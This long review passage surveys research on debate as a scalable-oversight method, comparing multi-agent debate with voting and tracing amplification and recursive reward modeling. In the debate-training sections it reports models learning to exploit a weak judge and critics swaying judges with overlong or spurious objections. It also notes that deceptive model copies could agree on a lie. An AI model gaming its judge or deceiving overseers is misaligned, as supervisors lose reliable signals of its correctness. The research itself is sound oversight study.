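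Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested judges who answered without help. They replaced human judges with language models weaker than the debaters and extended the tasks beyond reading to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's answer was assigned at random. But as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarize the results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered directly, and it could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

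This suggests that much of the earlier benefit came from giving the judge evidence from a text they could not see. That is valuable, but it is different from helping a judge check an argument they can read in full. If a future system writes a research plan or a large program, the supervisor will often have access to all of it and still be unable to tell whether it is sound.

### When one critique is enough

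In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate with no information hidden and no model forced to lie. A model called the proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution. A critic, the same model in another role, decides for itself whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. The paper compares this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

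The problems came from CodeContests+, a set of programming tasks, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles whose solution is a pattern on a grid. A program can check solutions to both. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, the average of one score for recognizing right solutions and another for recognizing wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. They also read transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution instead of summarizing what the others had written.

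| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge checked the solution, consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% / 31% |
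| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% / 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. The main benefit was that judges approved fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters if the verdicts are used as rewards in training, because each wrong approval reinforces a flawed answer.

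Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94 to 99% of cases. This differs from the 2018 complexity analogy, in which each further statement lets the judge decide harder questions. One explanation is that the judges could check a specific objection, such as an input on which the program fails, without the dispute being narrowed further. Later statements could matter more in longer arguments with no such decisive point. On the programming tasks, judges given a second independent consultant still did worse than judges given a debate, so the extra computation does not explain debate's advantage there.

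Five pairings are too few to establish the rule. Elasky and colleagues call it a hypothesis and say their data cannot separate the effect of the critic's advantage over the judge from that of more general differences in ability. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

### People and models as judges

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a study of judges who already had an opinion. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger flight and mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three turns of at most 100 words. The judges stated their view before and after the debate. About half started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one.

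The study divided 507 human participants among five conditions. In the plain debate condition, the share of right answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, it did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Debate's final advantage over consultancy was about 9 points, smaller than its 16-point rise, because the debate group happened to start lower. The questions had two possible answers, so 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

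Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers pooled the verdicts of small groups and weighted each verdict by the judge's confidence. Participants who had read the debate gained nothing further from the discussion after it. High confidence was a less reliable sign of a correct judgment than in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. Judgments made with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time.

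Most language models did not improve as judges. Of five commercial models given no instructions about what to believe, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the decline narrowly missed statistical significance. None of three small open models improved, and one, Gemma-3-4B, dropped from 72% to 48%. When the researchers told the models to hold a particular belief at the start, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 7 and 10 points. The paper's title is therefore a little too sweeping, since some weaker models did correct their judgments.

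Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The commercial models had probably been trained on the relevant facts and started at about 85% or higher, which left little to gain. This explanation fits the hidden-text experiments, where neither people nor models could know the answer beforehand, and Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairings, in which the critic could see something the judge had missed. The human result is harder to generalize because the researchers wrote the statements themselves without having specialists check them. The questions were also difficult because they were obscure, whereas oversight is most needed for work that takes many steps of reasoning.

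### A change of judge and a change of use

All of these experiments use a judge who knows less or can do less than the debaters, and nearly all measure whether that judge reaches the right verdict. They stay close to the 2018 proposal in these respects but differ from it in two others.

First, language models took over much of the judging. In the original plan, a model that judged debates was to learn from human verdicts. Later studies mostly used a ready-made weaker model as the judge. Models are cheaper than people, and an experiment can use tens of thousands of their verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make a weaker model the realistic judge rather than a stand-in for a person. But results from one kind of judge do not carry over to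 the other. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, people judged more accurately than models in every condition, and in that of Carro and colleagues, people gained from debates that made no difference to most models. A study with model judges is therefore weak evidence about whether debate would help a person.

Second, most researchers ran debates to obtain a verdict but did not use it to train the debaters. Michael and colleagues had sketched how to train a judge on human verdicts, let debaters improve by arguing against themselves before that judge, and have people keep correcting the judge. Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments but did not train any models. The 2018 proposal depends on whether a model rewarded for winning becomes more honest or learns to fool the judge, and only training can show which happens.

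*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) studies this question with QuALITY. One experiment separates the effect of the training from that of the format by comparing debate with double consultancy, where two consultants argue for opposite answers without responding to each other. If each side speaks only once, the judge reads the same kind of transcript in both cases, and only the goal of the training differs. Judges were equally accurate in both cases before training. Afterwards, they were more accurate with the models trained to win debates, so something about the goal of beating an opponent had made the arguments more informative.

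In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues moved from choosing between two given answers to solving problems. They trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticizes her solution. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained during the experiment, judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure the outcome.

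Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge, and her reward kept rising while her solutions got worse. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and her accuracy did not collapse. The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward. Debate thus closed about 45% of the small gap between training without debate and training with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain in accuracy, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. They also found that Alice exploited a weaker judge faster, but that an extra round in which she replied to Bob could make up for this. An experiment without training would not show this benefit of rebuttals.

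The arrangement worked only with a limit on the length of Bob's critiques. In early trials without one, Bob wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left Bob less room to explain a real mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to fooling the judge unless developers add restrictions of this kind. They also discuss a similar experiment from the same year by Wells and colleagues, in which the solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections.

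## How did debate become a method for improving answers?

In 2023, while the group at New York University was testing whether debates could help a less informed judge, a team at MIT and Google Brain used "debate" for a method of improving answers. In multi-agent debate, several language models read each other's answers and revise their own until they agree. There is usually no weaker judge, and the aim is to make the final answer correct more often. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reviews 141 studies of the method and describes it as a way to improve the accuracy and robustness of systems built on language models.

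### Three copies and a consensus prompt

The version that many later studies adopt comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. It involves no training and works entirely through prompts:

1. Several copies of one model receive the same question, and each answers it alone.
2. Each copy then receives the other copies' answers and a "consensus prompt", which asks it to use them as advice and give an updated answer.
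3. The copies repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds. They usually end up agreeing, and if they do not, later versions of the method take a majority vote.

In one of the paper's examples, two copies of a language model calculate how many gems are in a chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first copy gives the number of rubies as 40 and the total as 225. The second calculates 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595. After reading this, the first copy corrects the number of rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. In the next round, it switches to the second copy's answer of 595, which is correct.

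To limit the cost, Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of debate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two tasks of 100 problems each. The arithmetic problems used six numbers, and the school mathematics problems came from GSM8K, a standard set of word problems.

| Method | Arithmetic | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| One copy that reviews its own answer | 72.1 | 75.0 |
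| Majority vote among several copies | 69.0 | 81.0 |
| Debate among three copies | 81.8 | 85.0 |

Debate's gain over voting is large in arithmetic but only four points in school mathematics, where the paper gives margins of error of 3.5 points for debate and 3.9 for voting. The comparison also favours debate because each debater answers more than once, so a debate produces more text than a vote among the same number of copies.

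On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, debate raised accuracy from 63.9% to 71.1%. Du and colleagues included no voting baseline for this or their other factual tasks, on the grounds that the answers were hard to compare. That is true of the short biographies they also had the models write, but MMLU answers are single letters, which are easy to compare.

Du and colleagues found cases in which every copy of the model began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote could not have done. Some groups, however, settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. Prompts that made the copies more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. Without such prompts, the copies agreed quickly, which the researchers thought might be a result of training on human feedback.

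### Opposing debaters and a panel of referees

A second early version looks more like a debating contest. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) wanted to solve a problem they called Degeneration-of-Thought, in which a model reviewing its own answer tends to repeat its first idea even if it is wrong. They had an opponent review the answer instead. One debater answers, a second has instructions to disagree and propose its own answer, and a judge decides after each round whether to stop. By default, the same model plays all three roles.

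In one of their puzzles, a circle rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. The smaller circle turns four times, one more than the obvious answer of three, because the trip around the larger circle adds a turn. A model reviewing its own work stayed with three, while the debate reached four. On 200 such puzzles, GPT-3.5 got 26.0% right alone, 29.5% with a majority vote over several attempts and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 got 51.0% right without debate.

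The other task was translating ambiguous Chinese sentences. A literal translation of one has an army "eat up" an enemy division instead of destroying it. Professional translators rated the results from 1 to 5. Liang and colleagues also varied which model debated and which judged, using GPT-3.5 as the stronger model and Vicuna-13B as the weaker one.

| Debaters | Judge | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 3.20 |
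| Weaker | Stronger | 3.25 |
| Stronger | Weaker | 3.47 |
| Stronger | Stronger | 3.69 |

Liang and colleagues concluded that strong debaters with a weak judge work better than the reverse. The 2018 proposal also put a weak judge over strong debaters, but Liang and colleagues were asking which role needs the better model to produce a good translation. The result is less encouraging for oversight than it sounds, because most of the gain from debate depended on the judge's ability. Without debate, GPT-3.5 averaged about 3.42 when the paper's ratings for its three types of sentence are weighted by the number of sentences in each. Debate raised this to 3.69 with an equally strong judge but only to 3.47 with the weaker one.

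*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used debate to grade text rather than write it. Studies that rely on human graders often use several, so *ChatEval* has a team of language models discuss the quality of an answer before giving a verdict. The team agreed with human ratings more closely than a single model did, though giving every member the same role description could make the grading worse. Because it judges another system's work, *ChatEval* is closer to oversight than the other two methods. But the graders work as colleagues, and no weaker party has to decide between them. Testing them against human ratings also assumes that people can judge the text well.

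### What the papers cite

Du and colleagues say their method was inspired by *The Society of Mind*, a book in which the AI researcher Marvin Minsky described the mind as many simple parts working together. They compare the method to a student solving an exam question in two ways and looking for the mistake when the answers differ. They cite the 2018 debate proposal, call it the work "most similar" to theirs, and correctly state the main difference, which is that people assess the debates in that proposal. But they mention it among other techniques for getting accurate answers, and they don't start from the problem of supervising systems more capable than people.

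Liang and colleagues do not cite the 2018 proposal. They present debate as a familiar human way of solving problems and mention Du and colleagues as working on a similar idea at the same time. It would therefore be wrong to say that they repurposed an oversight method. They may have arrived at two debaters and a judge independently, since debating contests used that form long before AI research did.

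Later papers sometimes describe the safety proposal only at second hand. In *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs*, Yong, Li and colleagues (2025) present a system that suggests unexpected products to users of the Chinese shopping app Dewu. The system uses multi-agent debate to check a language model's guesses about what a person might like, with a consensus prompt almost identical to that of Du and colleagues. The paper also describes the 2018 proposal in nearly the same words as Du and colleagues do, as a "debate procedure to verify the accuracy and safety of powerful AI agents". It omits Du and colleagues' next sentence, about people judging the debates, and instead says that such approaches improve reasoning and factuality by letting models communicate. Yong, Li and colleagues measure success partly by how often users clicked on something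 new, which rose by 4.85%.

Some papers also confuse the two ideas in the other direction, citing oversight experiments as examples of multi-agent debate. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, study how to combine 128 answers from one model. Their review of earlier work lists the hidden-text experiment by Khan and colleagues next to the two methods from 2023. It describes the experiment as showing that debate brings out factual errors a single model would repeat, and does not mention the judges. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, say that multi-agent debate originally had two purposes, combining the knowledge of several models and supervising superhuman ones. These papers show how writers come to merge the two ideas, but not how often they do so.

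Most of the field has settled on a narrower goal. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, notes that in most of the papers he reviewed, problem-solving means answering benchmark questions, scored against known right answers. The models generally do this without human help. Tillmann treats a judge, a majority vote and a consensus as three ways of getting a single answer from the group. The judge in such a system is a component that can raise or lower the score, whereas in oversight debate the judge is the supervisor the procedure is meant to help.

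### How much a vote can do without argument

If the aim is to get more answers right, debate competes with simpler ways of combining several answers. The simplest is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer, which is also called self-consistency when done with one model.

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that a model picks the right one 60% of the time. Someone asks five times, and the attempts are independent. The majority is right if at least three of the five answers are right:

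- exactly three right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 34.6%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 25.9%
- all five right: 0.6⁵ = 7.8%

Voting raises accuracy by eight points, to about 68%, although no copy has read another's answer. With nine attempts, accuracy rises to about 73%.

The gain from voting depends on how the mistakes are distributed. If the model always answers 60% of the questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others, all five copies agree every time and the vote is still right 60% of the time. If the model sometimes answers a question correctly but gives a particular wrong answer more often, voting makes the result worse. Real models' mistakes are partly random and partly consistent, so researchers have to measure the effect of voting alone to tell what debate adds.

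### Debate and voting at similar cost

Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, compared debate with other methods on accuracy, time and money. They ran GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions, three of them medical, under many settings. No method was best on every dataset, but Medprompt, which involves no debate, did best overall and cost less. It asks the same question several times with the options reshuffled and combines the answers. On 50 of the trick puzzles from Liang and colleagues, turned into multiple-choice questions, the opposing-debaters method got at most 52% right and a plain vote got 56%, a difference of two questions. Averaged over all the datasets, the opposing-debaters method's final answers were worse than the first debater's opening answers, because the opponent was instructed to disagree even when the opening answer was right.

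A better prompt can also make debate unnecessary. In *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on common-sense questions, school mathematics and logic. Without a worked example in the prompt, a single model averaged 67.4% and a debate among three copies averaged 71.7%. With one, the single model averaged 75.6%, ahead of the debate at 73.9%. The researchers identified two ways discussions go wrong. Most often, a debater with the right answer gives it up after reading the other debaters' responses. In other cases, a judge chooses the wrong side.

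*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) most clearly separates voting from arguing. A debate that ends in a vote combines several answers with an exchange between the models. Choi and colleagues had five copies of a model each give an answer, recorded the result a vote would give at that point, and then let the copies debate. The vote therefore used only part of the computation needed for the full debate.

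Three studies from 2026 controlled the amount of computation more strictly. The largest, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), tested 23 small models and compared three-round debates among three copies of a model with a vote over nine separate answers. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) applied the same limit on text length to a single answer, a vote among three answers and a two-sided debate. The table shows the percentage of right answers in these studies. For Choi and colleagues, it shows the result of the two-round debate. MuSiQue is a set of questions that require combining several facts.

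| Study and task | Model | One answer | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, average of seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Choi and colleagues, average of seven benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |
| Ferreira and colleagues, average of four tasks | 23 small models | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| Hu and colleagues, MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 43.7 | 40.3 |
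| Hu and colleagues, MuSiQue | Ministral 3 8B | 48.3 | 47.0 | 49.0 |
| Hu and colleagues, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3 | 60.7 | 83.3 |
| Hu and colleagues, GSM8K | Ministral 3 8B | 90.7 | 79.3 | 74.7 |

Debate usually beats a single answer but rarely beats a vote. With Qwen, voting's average lead comes entirely from the arithmetic task, where voting got 99% right and debate got 76%. The two are level on the other six benchmarks. With Llama, voting leads by about two and a half points even when arithmetic is excluded. Voting's clear win on arithmetic is striking because Du and colleagues had reported debate's largest advantage over voting on that task, although the models and problems were different.

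The low score for voting with Ministral on GSM8K is probably an artefact. Hu and colleagues suspect that they made the model's answers too random for arithmetic. On MuSiQue, their debates used far more of the allowance than their votes did, so debate's one win there may be partly due to extra computation.

Ferreira and colleagues had both methods produce the same number of answers, and the two wrote about the same amount of text. Debate still processed 3.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that models read and write, because each debater reads the others' answers in every round. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In a test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the models read each other's answers once, then stayed flat in later rounds. The researchers also found a fault that may affect other studies. When a debate grows longer than a model can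 take in, the software cuts it off without warning. Correcting this turned debate's 1.8-point deficit into a tie.

The third study, *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), compares debate with letting a model try again on its own. It ran ten copies of a model for three rounds, with each copy seeing the other nine's answers in one condition and only its own in another. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens and was no more accurate. In the worst cases, debaters adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time, and reading the others' reasoning led them to abandon up to 70% of answers that had been right. In one configuration, the share of problems that at least one copy had solved was 32 percentage points higher than the share the group got right.

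Most of this evidence comes from GPT-3.5 or from small open models, which are much weaker than the best models of 2026. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models partly because leading models get nearly everything right on these benchmarks, which leaves little for debate to improve. The results are good evidence about the methods as their inventors tested them in 2023, but weaker evidence about harder problems and stronger models.

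### Why arguing might add nothing on average

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model of debate, each debater keeps a number for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its number. Formally, the debater draws its probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these numbers as its parameters, then uses those probabilities to draw an answer.

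Take a question with two possible answers and a debater with 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so that it answers correctly 60% of the time. It reads the group's five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the matching number for each. If *c* of the five are right, its new chance of answering correctly is

(3 + *c*) / 10.

Five right answers would raise the debater's chance of being right to 80%, and five wrong ones would lower it to 30%. If every debater is right 60% of the time, the number of right answers, *c*, is 3 on average, so the average chance after the exchange is 6/10, the same as before. The debater's chance of being right after round *t*, *p*ₜ, is therefore a martingale, which means that its expected value, given everything up to the previous round, is *p*ₜ₋₁. The same happens in Pólya's urn, where someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds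 another of the same colour. The share of red balls changes with each draw, but its expected value stays the same.

This also explains how a debate can do worse than a vote. If all five debaters always end up agreeing, the group is right exactly as often as each member, which is still 60% of the time. A vote before the debate would have been right 68% of the time. The debate loses the advantage of having five debaters because it makes their answers depend on one another.

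The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the debaters a given debater reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. The second is that each debater gives every answer equal weight, whatever argument comes with it. This excludes the effect that advocates of debate hope for, that good arguments persuade more often than bad ones. If they do, right answers gain a larger share of the debaters and accuracy rises with each round. The theorem assumes that arguments have no such effect, but does not prove it.

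The evidence on whether arguments improve debaters' answers is mixed. Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of individual debaters stayed roughly flat over the rounds, as the theorem predicts. Ferreira and colleagues found that debaters changed from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. In their homogeneous debates, 42.9% of wrong first-round majorities were overturned, compared with 63.7% in mixed teams. Arguments, or at least seeing another answer, seem to have helped there, but voting over more answers helped just as much.

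Choi and colleagues then tried changing the procedure to favour correct answers. In one version, a debater that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Average accuracy with Qwen rose to about 83% after five rounds, but this method requires the answer key. They also tested two versions that relied on the majority answer instead. In one, debaters kept an answer if it matched the previous majority, and in the other, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both reached about 76% after two rounds, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the 76.9% from a vote without debate.

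### When debate does help

Several of these studies also found conditions that favour debate. Smit and colleagues greatly improved the opposing-debaters method by changing how strongly the prompt told the debaters to agree, and in some cases it then outperformed every method without debate. They concluded that debate is hard to tune rather than ineffective. But the best settings differed between datasets, so someone with a new kind of question would not know them in advance.

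The rule for ending a debate also affects accuracy. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) compared seven such rules using small Llama models, keeping everything else the same. Rules that required agreement did 2.8 points better on knowledge tests, while voting rules did 13.2 points better on reasoning tests. The advantage of voting came almost entirely from two of the three reasoning tests, a reading test and a set of murder mysteries. On the third, the difference was 0.2 points. Adding debaters helped slightly, and longer discussion before the vote slightly reduced accuracy.

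It might be possible to hold a debate only when it is likely to help. Hu and colleagues found that choosing the best of the three methods for each MuSiQue question would have raised accuracy by about 14 points, but this again requires knowing the answers. They used disagreement among three votes as a practical signal. When all three differed, debate with Llama corrected 16 wrong results and spoiled 2 right ones. When at least two agreed, it corrected 31 and spoiled 35. Disagreement can identify questions on which a debate is unlikely to do harm, but it misses most of those on which a debate would help. Hu and colleagues attribute 66% of the helpful cases to votes that were unanimous and wrong, but their counts for Llama give 36%, and reach 66% only if two-to-one votes are included.

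The strongest defence of debate comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested it on a different task. Two different models had to decide whether a response from GPT-4 contained an error. Their verdicts were scored with F2, which combines the share of real errors a method finds with the share of its alarms that are justified, giving more weight to the first. They compared competitive debate, in which each model defends an assigned verdict, with consensus-seeking debate and their own collaborative version. In the collaborative version, each model adds evidence the other has missed, looks for weaknesses in its own claims and supports those claims with quotations that software checks against the text.

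The better of GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B scored 82.2 alone. Voting scored 81.5, consensus debate 85.0, collaborative debate 86.3 and competitive debate 56.4. Collaborative debate also beat voting when both used the same amount of computation. The advantage depended on the two models having similar ability. When GPT-4o-mini worked with the weaker Mistral Small, collaborative debate scored 79.2, lower than GPT-4o-mini alone.

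This partly conflicts with the results of Ferreira and colleagues, whose mixed teams did about one point worse than a vote among the same models. The tasks may explain the difference. Two models checking a long response for errors can detect different problems, whereas a school mathematics problem has one short answer, so votes are easy to count.

Competitive debate scored poorly in this experiment, but the same model played the first debater and the judge, so the experiment did not test a weaker judge supervising stronger debaters. Nor were the debaters trained to get better at exposing false claims. The result is therefore limited evidence against the 2018 proposal, which also set debaters against each other. Chen and colleagues also argue theoretically that competing debaters may settle into messages that give the judge no information, though they accept that experiments such as that of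 Khan and colleagues show competition can also be informative. Their proof that collaboration is at least as good compares the worst stable outcome of competition with the best stable outcome of collaboration, and this choice largely determines the result. The proof also assumes that collaborating debaters want to inform the judge, whereas Irving, Christiano and Amodei made their game zero-sum because they could not take this for granted.

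### A different question from oversight

A person choosing between debate and voting for school mathematics wants the most right answers for the money. A supervisor who cannot tell whether a more capable system is right needs a way to check its work, which voting does not provide. If the system has learned a plausible mistake, five copies of it will all make that mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Copies of a deceptive system may all tell the same lie. Debate as a means of oversight should therefore be compared, as in the judge experiments, with a judge who has no help and a judge who hears only one side.

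The martingale result does not carry over to oversight either, because it requires a debater and the peers it reads to be equally likely to be right, while oversight assumes that the debaters know more than the judge. A judge who only counted answers would also learn nothing from one debater defending the truth and another defending a falsehood. If the judge started with a count of 1 for each answer, the debate would raise both counts to 2 and leave the judge at 50%. The judges in the New York University experiment with human debaters did much better than 50%, so the content of the debates must have influenced them, though much of that content was quotations from the hidden text.

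Voting is still relevant to oversight because a supervisor could skip the debate and accept the answer that most copies of the strong system give. If the system is honest and its errors are mostly random, this may be more accurate than a weak judge's verdict, and it takes less compute. Debate would then be worth the extra compute only if it helped on questions where most copies give the same wrong answer. Researchers can identify these questions afterwards on benchmarks with an answer key, but the studies that compare methods at equal compute mostly report averages over all questions. Those averages show that multi-agent debate is often a poor use of compute, but they don't show whether it would help a supervisor when a vote fails.

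## What became of amplification?

In amplification, a person works out an answer with help from AI assistants and a model learns from the result, whereas the judge of a debate chooses between finished answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed this for tasks that no single person can do or judge well, such as designing a transit system or securing a large computer network. Parts of the idea later appeared in methods for answering questions, summarizing books and training models to reason. Some of these methods came from the 2018 paper, while others have roots in older NLP work.

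### Splitting, answering and imitating

The algorithm needs a person, *H*, and a model, *X*, that is still learning.

1. *H* receives a question and asks a smaller question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of *X* answers the smaller question. *H* can repeat this several times.
3. *H* combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
4. *X* learns to give that answer directly, from the question alone.

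At first the model *X* answers at random, so the person *H* gets no useful help from it. *X* then learns the simple answers that *H* can give alone. Using *X* for those, *H* can answer slightly harder questions, which *X* learns too, and so on. The method works as long as *H* with several copies of *X* does a little better than one copy alone. To save *H*'s time, a second model learns to imitate how *H* splits questions and combines replies, and it produces the training data for *X*.

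The Go program AlphaZero improves through a similar cycle, but the rules of Go determine who has won. Amplification has no such outside score, so the standard for a good answer depends on how the person splits the question and weighs the replies. For a question about a transit system, those choices include value judgments about cost and risk.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks. One uses a permutation, σ, a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new place, and asks where an item *x* ends up after many applications of the rule. The task splits in half:

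σ^(2*k*)(*x*) = σ^*k*(σ^*k*(*x*)).

To follow an item through 12 applications, *H* asks *X* where it is after 6, and then where an item starting there would be after 6 more. *H* can look up single applications, so *H* can work out two or three without help. Once *X* has learned those, *H* and *X* together can handle 4 to 7 applications, then 8 to 15, and eventually 32 to 63. Errors can build up. If *X* is right 95% of the time at one level, and its errors are independent, both answers needed for a longer question will be right about 90% of the time.

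On all five tasks, *X* learned almost as quickly as a model that was shown the right answers. Training took about twice as much computation per question, but it needed input from the expert *H* only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers.

In every experiment, however, *H* was a hand-written program. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results provide no evidence on whether people can break interesting real tasks into parts. The experimental tasks also had answers that a computer could work out, which made progress easy to measure but left out the difficulty amplification is meant to address.

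In amplification, splitting questions serves only to produce training data, and the finished model answers in one go. Most later NLP methods instead split every question they answer and train nothing on the result. Safety researchers, meanwhile, added a check on the model itself. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person, assisted by the model, also inspects the model from time to time during training.

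### Factored cognition

Amplification assumes that people can break intellectual work into pieces small enough to do or check one at a time. Research on this assumption is called factored cognition. Ought (2020), a machine learning lab, tested it in an experiment with people and no AI. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and supported those with quotations. A second expert looked for quotations that undermined them. Each of the other participants judged single steps without seeing the rest of the argument. If any step looked invalid, the whole claim counted as false.

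Ought analyzed 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method was right 69% of the time. It accepted 11 claims, 10 of them correctly, but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, and with two other settings accuracy was only 59% and 55%. Participants also disagreed widely when judging the same step.

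Some mistakes came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was spread across the review, so no short quotation could convey it.

### Help with evaluation

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed using AI assistants to help people evaluate work rather than produce it. In recursive reward modeling, people first train an assistant on a task they can judge unaided. That assistant helps them judge a more capable one, which helps them judge the next. For example, people training an AI system to write fantasy novels would take too long to read every draft, so assistants could summarize the plot, check the grammar and report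 on how the characters develop, all of which are easier than writing the novel.

Leike and colleagues describe this as a form of iterated amplification in which the model learns from rewards instead of by imitation. It relies on work being easier to evaluate than to produce. They leave open whether an assistant's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next system. They also warn that if nobody thinks to check some aspect of the work, the new system may do anything in that respect. *AI Alignment* adds the problem that people may lack tools good enough to notice deception by the reward model or the system it trains.

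OpenAI's alignment team tried both amplification and recursive reward modeling on a real language task. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) presents its method as an approach to scalable oversight that can count as either one. Christiano and Leike managed the team, so the method clearly descends from the two proposals.

In this method, a program cuts a book into passages and GPT-3 summarizes each one. The model then summarizes groups of summaries until a single summary covers the book. People train the model by writing example summaries or choosing the better of two. They compare each summary only with the passage or summaries it was based on, so they don't have to read the book. Collecting the same feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

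For the final test, researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020 and assigned two people to read each one in full. Both readers wrote a summary, then rated the model's summaries and each other's. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received 6 out of 7, and more than 15% received 5, but their average rating was well below that of the human summaries. Wu and colleagues also tested their models on BookSum, a benchmark for summarizing books. Their best score on ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, was 43.2, compared with 39.5 for the best earlier system. The readers' ratings are better evidence about oversight, because they come from people who knew the whole book and were judging the result of piecemeal supervision.

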